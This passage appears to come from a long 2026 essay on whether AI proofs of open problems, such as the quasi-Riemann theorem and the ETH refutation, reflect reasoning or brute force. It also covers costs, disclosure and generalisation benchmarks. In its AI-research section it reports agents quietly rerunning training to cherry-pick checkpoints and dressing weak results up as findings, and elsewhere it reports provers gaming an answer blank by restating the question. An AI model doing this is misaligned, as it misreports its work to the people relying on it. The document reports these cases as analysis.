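The sign error also shows that the 722 manuscripts are not all independent evidence. For example, four other papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann theorem. That theorem has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has rechecked, and the later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis also implies it. But a mistake in a widely used result without a Lean proof could invalidate several papers at once.

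### The cost of each success

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. At that rate, if every problem had one run and failures cost as much as successes, the 4,000 runs cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total. That is about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 families of results, or $1,700 to $17,100 per full solution.

The true cost is probably higher, because an agent can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches a limit. If failed runs took three times as much computing as successful ones, each family would cost about $3,000 to $30,000. These figures don't include the work of the mathematicians who now have to read the papers, and it's unclear whether they include the Lean proofs.

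Even the highest of these figures is tiny compared with the cost of the Navier–Stokes run, which NPR estimates at $15 million or more, including failures on other Millennium problems. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the agents wrote 4 to 80 billion tokens on all 4,000 problems combined, fewer than the 130 billion the swarm wrote on Navier–Stokes alone.

GPT-6 Astra cost at least $44,000 per solved Erdős problem, which is also more than any of these estimates. But the problems were different, Astra had to write every proof in Lean, and the October model was newer, so the difference in cost doesn't measure how much any one change helped.

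### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to disclose

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published advice on what a company should disclose about results like these. Its nine members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided to set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

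The group drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Its further recommendations are for companies that do so anyway. When a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should publish it in the usual way. The group asks for much more when nobody understands it yet:

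| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Published them for ten results |
| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Published ten |
| The time taken and the estimated cost | Gave estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Gave the total number tried |
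| An explanation of how it chose the problems | Gave none in its announcement |
| Lean proofs as far as possible | Provided them for about 42% of manuscripts and promised more |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases |
| Publication in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Money for mathematicians to study the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

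OpenAI did not follow the group's main request. It argues that testing internal models on mathematics is important for developing tools for scientists, and says it is working to release this one responsibly. The funding promise also falls short in one respect, because AGMAI wanted existing nonprofit institutions, not the companies, to decide which work to support.

Some mathematicians reject the whole approach. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "total disregard" for the norms of research and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation is fair on the main request, but OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August. The number of problems tried is especially useful because nobody could estimate a success rate without it.

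The missing prompts and reasoning matter most for judging how the model worked. A prompt that suggests a promising method leaves the model much less to discover, and readers can't rule out such hints for the other 362 families. The ten summaries may not be typical, and a summary can leave out most of the dead ends. Without access to the model, outsiders can't run it several times on the same problem to see how often it succeeds.

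### What is left of the brute-force explanation

The release is strong evidence that AI systems can solve open problems without running thousands of agents. One agent with a few million tokens was enough for hundreds of results, 300 of them at least partly checked in Lean. The model must have been good at choosing what to try, since even 20 million tokens are far too few for blind enumeration. Part of that skill may come from a huge amount of trial and error in training, which the three hours don't include. But a model that can apply what it learned to new problems is doing at least guided search.

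The kinds of results are also evidence against brute force, though weaker. Brute force is most useful for finding counterexamples, because a program can generate objects and test them one at a time, and only 21% of the families are counterexamples. However, this label is only a rough guide to whether brute force could help. One manuscript in *OpenAI Math Collection* argues that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. This is a claim about every possible colouring, but if it's true, a known theorem guarantees that some finite set of points can't be coloured that way either, and a computer could look for one. Some counterexamples, such as Astra's answer to Erdős problem 1, can't be found by testing objects one at a time.

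OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and if it favoured ones that suit a language model, the success rate on a typical open problem would be lower. But Leech and colleagues count results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, so the total doesn't seem to depend on obscure problems that nobody had tried. Important problems aren't necessarily difficult, though, and some of the 90 results may be special cases.

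The model also failed on nine out of ten problems, and it's unclear whether more attempts would help. A second run on the roughly 3,600 failures would solve about 340 more if the model had a 9.3% chance on every problem, but almost none if it always solves the same tenth. Astra's successes on Erdős problems were concentrated in a few of them, which suggests that a second run would add little. OpenAI could find out by rerunning the model on a random sample of the failures.

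Two of the most important results are poor evidence about what one agent can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the quasi-Riemann theorem or for a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special family of geometric objects. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the quasi-Riemann theorem needed far more than three hours of computing. That is plausible for a 199-page paper on one of the hardest questions in mathematics, but the only departure Constantin describes is that a person edited the text for readability. If the extra work was mostly computing, the hardest problems may still need much more search than one ordinary run provides.

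## What mathematicians find when they read the proofs

OpenAI published a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of its October results, so for the others the finished proof is the best evidence of how the model worked. A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, but an expert can often tell where each step came from and how hard it would have been to think of.

### Calculations, combinations and new ideas

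A proof may depend on a long calculation, a new combination of known methods, or a new idea. A long calculation is the easiest of these to produce by brute force, because a system can extend it one case at a time and keep whatever works. But carrying out a good plan can also require a long calculation, so length alone is weak evidence of brute force.

A new idea is the hardest thing to produce by making many attempts, since nobody can list the unknown ideas and try each one. However, an idea may look new only because the reader works in a different field. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that extends his 2016 theorem about games whose players share entangled particles. The proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that he thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know.

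Known methods, unlike unknown ideas, can be listed and combined. A field with 1,000 methods has about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand agents could cover them all by trying 50 each. One agent with five million tokens would have only ten tokens per pair, so it would have to judge which pairs were promising. Making two methods work together can also take far more effort than choosing them.

So far, readers have mostly found combinations of existing ideas. Even Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, says that Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics.

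### The quasi-Riemann theorem

Experts have studied the quasi-Riemann theorem more closely than most AI results. The non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts all equal ½. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions get narrower farther from the real axis.

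OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no non-trivial zero has a real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The error in the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is therefore at most roughly x^(7/8). When x is 10^80, this bound is about 10^70, compared with about 10^40 under the full hypothesis.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł calls the implications "staggering", because most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from this weaker version.

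### How the proof works

The proof calculates one average in two ways and shows that a zero too far to the right would make the answers disagree.

A simpler sum, which adds up a score for each whole number up to x, shows why a zero has this effect. A number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise it scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So 6 scores 1, 7 scores −1 and 12 scores 0. These scores are the coefficients of 1/zeta, which becomes infinite wherever zeta is zero. As a result, if zeta has a zero with real part β, the sum must sometimes reach nearly x^β or more in size. Proving that the sum never grows much faster than x^(7/8) would therefore prove the quasi-Riemann theorem, but nobody knew how to do this directly.

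OpenAI's proof uses a different average, which comes from the cubic theta function. This is a highly symmetric function connected with the numbers a + bω, where a and b are whole numbers and ω is a complex cube root of 1. Baiying Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, summarises the argument, which in outline goes like this:

1. Form a smoothed average of the theta function's coefficients.
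2. Use the function's symmetry to show that this average is small.
3. Rewrite the average with Poisson summation, a standard formula that turns a sum over evenly spaced points into a sum over frequencies. The main term now contains 1/L, where L is a relative of the zeta function. A zero of L too far to the right would make this term large.
4. Show that the remaining terms are too small to cancel the main one. Each involves another relative of zeta, which might have badly placed zeros of its own. But every such zero forces certain sums to be unusually large at the same time, and this can't happen often enough to matter.
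5. Conclude that the main term is small too, so L has no zero that far to the right. The same then follows for zeta.

The proof does this twice. The first version of the average gives a boundary of 11/12. The second version includes extra prime factors, and the boundary becomes

B = 11/12 − ℓ/4

where ℓ measures the total size of those factors. OpenAI's paper takes ℓ = 1/6, which gives 7/8. A larger ℓ would give a better boundary, but the remaining terms soon become too large to control.

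*Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) gives a later, shorter proof in which the connection to the scores is easier to see. It uses numbers of the form a + bi and quartic Gauss sums, which multiply points on a circle by fourth roots of 1 and add the results. For numbers with no repeated prime factor, the square of such a sum is the score times a simple factor, so results about Gauss sums give information about the scores, and through them about the zeros.

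### What was new in it

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need them. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech describes it there as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof uses techniques that he and Radziwiłł had developed for a different problem, and he says in Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that seeing them in OpenAI's proof "was unexpected".

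According to Leech and colleagues, the paper contains a new sieve (a method for sifting whole numbers by their prime factors), but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who writes on his blog that the paper's result is one "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH [the Riemann hypothesis]".

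The theorem therefore comes from a new and unexpected combination of known methods. Two people who had built some of the tools hadn't thought of using them this way. This suggests that the model is good at choosing methods that might work together. But OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result and hasn't said how much computing it took, so the model could have tried a great many combinations first.

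### What others built on it

Within four days of the release, Baiying Liu had adjusted the proof's parameters to lower the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.874957. He also proved that no choice of parameters could do better without stronger estimates, so OpenAI's model had come within 0.00005 of the best boundary this version of the method allows. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) uses an additional estimate to lower the boundary to 0.8748867.

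Other papers built on the result. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends it to other number systems. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses it to bound a number that is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The proof of the full hypothesis in November made most of these bounds obsolete, but the papers still show that others could break the argument into parts and reuse it. They had some help from AI. Liu used Codex to search for better bounds and Claude to check the work.

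OpenAI's proof was longer than Ji's partly because it proved more. Ji's proof deals with one function instead of a whole family, and its boundary, 599/600, is much weaker. It is also shorter because it cites a published bound on the number of bad zeros instead of deriving one, and because it uses a version of the Gauss sums for which some awkward terms disappear.

### A short proof about Siegel zeros

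The October release also contained a much shorter proof of a related result, that Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of some relatives of the zeta function, and number theorists had tried to rule them out for about a century. The quasi-Riemann theorem also rules them out, but OpenAI's model found this shorter proof separately. Banks (2026) wrote it out in full in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*.

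Each of these functions comes with a rule that assigns 1, −1 or 0 to every prime. If the function had a Siegel zero, the rule would assign −1 to most primes over a long range. The proof uses a determinant, a number calculated from a square table of entries, to construct a whole number that isn't zero. Each of the −1 primes in a certain range divides this number many times over, so it must be at least some huge size T. But the entries of the table are too small for that, and they limit the number to about T^(13/16). Since no number can meet both conditions, there are no Siegel zeros. (These sizes leave out smaller terms, which Banks works out.)

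Banks notes that determinants of this kind are familiar in transcendence theory, which studies numbers such as π that don't satisfy any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proof needs only one fact about the zeta function's relatives, a classical inequality. Kerr saw a draft of Banks's paper and, in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026), replaced the determinant with the pigeonhole principle, the observation that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

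Brute force explains this proof poorly. The argument is short, every part has a purpose, and nothing in it resembles a long list of cases. All the ingredients had been available for years, so the hard part was seeing that they could be combined.

### The Erdős unit-distance conjecture

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does surprisingly well. On a large grid, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances, giving about 6n pairs. Other distances give more pairs on larger grids, but the number per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for any fixed exponent above 1, such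 as 1.01, the number of pairs would be less than n raised to that exponent for all large enough n.

The model found an infinite family of arrangements that break this limit. According to the website Live in the Future, Erdős's construction used numbers of the form a + bi, and the model replaced them with richer number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. To show that enough such systems exist, it used deep results from algebraic number theory that specialists in this kind of geometry rarely need.

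This too is a combination of known methods, but from fields that seldom meet. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model needed only a straightforward query, and that experts called its method "clever" and "elegant". The problem had not simply been neglected. Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of top Erdős problems a month earlier, partly to show that not all of them were easy, according to vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*

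*Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, a sceptical article on Gary Marcus's Substack, compares such models to the software that helped architects design more daring buildings. The comparison is a fair objection to calling the model smarter than mathematicians, but it doesn't mean the result came from brute force. A program that tested arrangements one at a time could never have refuted a claim about what happens as n grows without limit.

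### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether n variables, each either true or false, can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice of values takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods were known, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had used it to show that many other problems are hard.

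Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a constant, the exponent is

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. But the fraction shrinks slowly, from about 0.71 for a million variables to 0.36 for 10^100 variables (using natural logarithms), so the result matters for theory and not for solving actual puzzles.

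Within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a follow-up proof that gave up some speed for simplicity. Another researcher noticed that the result gives a slightly faster way to simulate nondeterministic machines, which are imaginary computers that can always guess correctly. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. By then, the physicist and blogger Siggy had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

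The quick simplification suggests that the refutation depends on an idea specialists could grasp in a day or two. It doesn't show that the idea was easy to find, since the hypothesis dates from 1999 and anyone simplifying a proof already knows that one exists.

### Exotic spheres in four dimensions

The newest case is too recent to say much about. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), six papers dated 4 December disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean has checked the main result. The conjecture said that any space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it smoothly, without creases. OpenAI's internal model constructed "exotic" spheres, which have that overall shape but can't be matched smoothly to the standard sphere.

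Topologists already had many candidates for such spheres but couldn't prove that any was exotic, so they will want to know how the papers distinguish an exotic sphere from an ordinary one. A very long calculation with a known method would be easier to attribute to brute force than a new method would. Experts have had only a day to read the papers, so it's too early to tell which one the papers use.

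### The dispute over unread proofs

Some AI proofs have taught mathematicians very little so far. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in September that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster, who had a competing result, called the paper terribly written but admitted that his own rushed papers weren't very well written either.

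De Toffoli and Duede have a more basic objection. They think a proof should let people see for themselves why a theorem is true. Someone who accepts 17 million lines of Lean is instead trusting the programs that checked them. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often trust work outside their own expertise, but they reply that a person could in principle check that work. This is a good argument for wanting readable proofs, but it has no bearing on whether the theorem is true or how a system found the proof.

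Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, focuses more on what happens after someone finds a proof than on how to define one. Others have to verify it, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work and eventually give it a place in the standard theory. AI speeds up the first steps much more than the later ones, so he expects a backlog of proofs that nobody has digested. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing.

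Tao also suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete when Alpöge released it, because he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard's comment from the same week that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

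McBurnett reports that by the end of November Michael Rubinstein had published a 265-page explanation and a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State had produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. AI models did most of the writing for both mathematicians, under their direction. The company Axiom had also extended the method to families of number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems that the company has not proved in Lean.

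### Is an unreadable proof a sign of brute force?

Rewriting a proof is a good way to find out why it was hard to read. If it was poorly written, a good rewrite should be shorter or clearer and show what each part is for. If it consists of thousands of unrelated cases, like the 1,834 configurations in the four-colour proof, a rewrite must still cover them all.

| Result | First version | After rewriting |
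|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann theorem | 199 pages | Shorter proof of a weaker bound |
| No Siegel zeros | Short but terse | Fully explained, then simplified |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI's paper | Simpler proofs within days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | About 300,000 lines of Lean (76,000 in a compact edition) |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | 166 pages | More readable version in two parts |

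None of these looks like a long list of cases that nobody could condense. The Riemann proof is the most convincing example because its shorter version is a Lean proof, which can't skip steps the way a prose summary can. The Navier–Stokes rewrite is weaker evidence, since a more readable argument isn't necessarily shorter.

People also write good proofs that are very hard to read, so difficulty alone doesn't show that a proof came from brute force. Tao recalls that when he was young, he found the papers of Jean Bourgain, one of the leading analysts of the last century, frustrating to read. By working through them, he learned how Bourgain thought.

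Proofs written by humans can also be unsound. In November Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

A proof's readability is weak evidence of whether the system reasoned or used brute force. Human authors often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma. Tao points out that AI can remove these signs, so that hard and easy steps look the same. A short, elegant proof could also be the only success in thousands of attempts.

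Readers would learn more from the false starts. Tao encourages authors to describe their false starts, and says AI tools reveal little about how they solve problems. OpenAI did release a document about the model's reasoning on the problem Yuen had worked on, but Yuen found it "interesting but opaque".

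## Whether the ability carries over to other problems

If a model found a proof by reasoning, it should also do fairly well on problems unlike those it has practised on. These problems can come from another field of mathematics, have an unusual form or notation, or lie outside mathematics.

There is strong evidence that the ability carries over to other fields of mathematics. OpenAI's October release alone includes problems on the zeta function, quantum games and colourings of the plane. OpenAI chose those problems itself, but First Proof's organisers also draw theirs from many subjects, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten in October. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave seven models the same 46 open problems, in areas from algebraic geometry to logic. One of the seven, GLM-5.3, was also the evaluator, so its approval is weak evidence that a proof is right.

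### Removing the names

A model that sees a theorem called `add_comm` can guess that it concerns a + b = b + a and recall a proof from its training text. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested how well models do without such clues, using the Natural Number Game, an exercise for people learning Lean. Players start from a few axioms for the whole numbers and prove the laws of arithmetic one at a time, with only basic tactics. Li took 68 problems from the game and put random characters into the names of the definitions, operations, axioms and theorems. At the strongest setting, the first line here might turn into the second:

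```lean
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n
theorem q7wK (n : xB4) : Rv3 uhZ n = n
```

The prompt still contained the definitions and earlier theorems under their new names. A model could work out that `Rv3` adds two numbers, but only by reading its definition.

Li used six settings, with a 0%, 2%, 10%, 28%, 57% or 100% chance of changing any given character. Each model attempted every problem five times at each setting, making 2,040 attempts in all. The models had to write each whole proof at once, without seeing Lean's error messages.

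All five models took significantly longer when the names changed. Accuracy results were mixed. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing differences at least this large between the settings if the names had no effect.

| Model | Type | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | General | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | General | 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Reasoning | 0.086 |
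| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reasoning | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | Specialised prover | 0.308 |

Li concludes that the general models relied partly on familiar names, while the other three kept their accuracy without them. The second conclusion is slightly too strong. The test found no clear drop for those three, but a small one would be easy to miss, and GPT-5's result is close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The slowdown could mean that the models had to search more, or only that random strings take more tokens to read and write.

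The renamed problems also keep the structure of ordinary arithmetic, so a model could recognise that structure and translate the names back. Li saw no model do this in its answers.

Even a clear drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals. *ALIAS* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 111 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how software systems behave. Unfamiliar names made the task harder by themselves, lowering one family of models' scores by 4.9 points and another's by 1.3. The general models in Li's test may have lost some accuracy for the same reason.

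Nobody seems to have repeated Li's test on the models that solved open problems in 2026. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) uses a milder change, renaming variables and hypotheses but leaving the mathematical terms unchanged. For the newest models, the open problems are better evidence against memorisation, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

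### Hiding the answer

Many competition problems, such as "find all x for which this equation holds", ask for an answer as well as a proof. The Lean version usually contains the answer, so the prover only has to justify it. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this Easy Mode. In its Hard Mode, the file has one `sorry` in place of the answer and another in place of the proof.

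Their system divides the work between two models from 2025. GPT-OSS-120B finds the answer in ordinary language, checks its own reasoning and writes the answer into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2 then makes 32 attempts at a proof. On PutnamBench, where 340 of the 660 problems ask for an answer, the results were:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Find the answer only | 293 of 340 (86%) |
| Prove the statement, with the correct answer supplied | 43 of 660 (6.5%) |
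| Prove it, with the answer GPT-OSS-120B found | 36 of 660 (5.5%) |
| Fill in both the answer and the proof in Lean | 23 of 660 (3.5%) |

The figures of 86% and less than 10% come from two different models on two different tasks, so the gap between them does not show that a model can solve a problem in one form but not in another. Finding an answer is also easier than proving it, since a solver can often work out a few small cases and guess the pattern.

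A fairer comparison keeps the prover the same. On an easier set of 244 school and competition problems, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 201 when GPT-OSS-120B had filled in the answers, but only 57 when the prover had to fill in both the answer and the proof. The answers can't have been very hard to find, because GPT-OSS-120B got all 197 of them right. Liu, Yin and colleagues think the prover had not trained on files with two blanks. The prover has learned something fairly narrow if an extra blank takes away most of its ability.

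Some attempts also filled in the blank for the answer by restating the question. Asked which x satisfy an equation, a model can answer "the set of x that satisfy it", which Lean accepts as true. The team excluded such proofs by hand.

PutnamBench scores have risen sharply since these provers appeared, though newer systems such as Aleph Prover may have been given the answers in the problem statements. AlphaProof Nexus, however, had to work out for itself whether to prove or disprove an open conjecture, as did GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems. This is a mild version of Hard Mode, because a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess than a formula.

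### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from outside mathematics. It contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. Each agent ran in an ordinary coding tool, once with web search and once without it.

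| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without | Tokens written per problem, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 194,000 |

The amount of text each model wrote doesn't explain these results well. DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much as Astra but solved about half as many problems. Astra's run cost $2.33 per problem. The experts at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found errors in their own solutions.

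Astra failed only one problem when it had web search, which asks for an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved that problem, and the solution depends on a loose reading of the question.

Chandra and colleagues describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a published result with known techniques. One problem is to do a calculation in four dimensions similar to one in a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to do it. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra got the right answer. Adapting a method to new conditions goes beyond recall, though it is a modest kind of reasoning.

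The models did almost as well without web search, so they must have memorised much of the physics literature. A few solutions could also have leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools on their problems. The grading covers only final answers, so a flawed derivation could still receive credit.

Older models have been less consistent. On *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing and extending physics research, GPT-5.6 Sol answered all eight parts of a condensed matter problem but only two of the six parts of a particle physics problem.

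### Inventing methods for AI research

Agents have done much worse at inventing methods in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a better way to train a language model. Their work was compared with a method that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

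Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying earlier techniques. In the full report, Owen puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which the shorter account treats as no improvement.

Both models then turned to something close to brute force. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, though neither write-up made this clear. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

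Lean checks every proof, so a theorem is still true if a system proves it once after 999 failed attempts. But training results vary by chance, so the best of 20 runs of a useless method will on average score nearly two standard deviations above a typical run, which can make the method seem to work.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human method in their training data. Astra partly rebuilt it and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried it and abandoned it after several bad experiments. Both coming up with an idea and carrying it out were therefore obstacles.

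In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no single score to improve. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. For each question it had six days and $3,000 in model credits, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's two papers and rated one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

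The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

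More compute would probably not have helped, because both runs ended with over half the budget for model use unspent. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them.

AI can still be useful in AI research despite these failures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. This is consistent with the failures if agents do the engineering while people decide what to try, much as the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes the division of labour. The failures may also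 soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR staff, reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Does success follow cheap checking?

One explanation for this pattern is that AI does well wherever a computer can easily check the answer. Developers can then have a model attempt millions of problems in training and reward the correct answers. When the model is in use, the scaffold can discard failures and try again. Neither approach works well for a question such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing. On this view, success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will do well in subjects where checking an answer requires an expert or an expensive experiment.

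Mowshowitz quotes a version of this argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky finds this alarming because improving AI is also partly testable.

Work within AI research supports the explanation. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human results on a fixed score. Two examples are a Prime Intellect project, in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model, and an Anthropic project, in which they looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one's judgements. Prime Intellect found that none of its latest runs produced a fundamentally new method, although some models chose experiments much better than others.

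Tests on office work support the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their own organisation that people have to grade, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Some tasks are easy to check but still hard for models. A program can score a computer game, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model reached 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as it went along. Epoch AI tested three other models on a complicated board game with 21 objectives, of which an expert achieves about 20. With a detailed strategy guide, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives than without it, and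 they stayed far below the expert.

Prose proofs are the opposite case. They take a lot of work to check, but models write them well, as First Proof and the 2025 olympiad showed.

Easy checking also can't explain why one model succeeds where another fails with the same checker. The smaller Gemini models had Lean too, but they solved none of the Erdős problems that the larger one solved.

The explanation better describes how models acquire an ability than how they use it. The games suggest that easy checking is not enough unless developers have trained the model on something similar. The prose proofs suggest that what a model learns from checked problems carries over to related work that no computer can check. A model that learned from checked problems is not therefore using brute force, any more than a student who learned from marked homework is, but there is reason to expect less of it in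 subjects far from its training.

### Choosing questions

Someone else had already decided what to prove in every problem, from the olympiads to the Riemann hypothesis. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation in physics comes only after someone has a theory, a good question about it and a way to turn that question into a calculation.

In their experience, agents asked for new problems focus on details that physicists find uninteresting. Agents are also bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one is too hard. They did not measure either weakness, and acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

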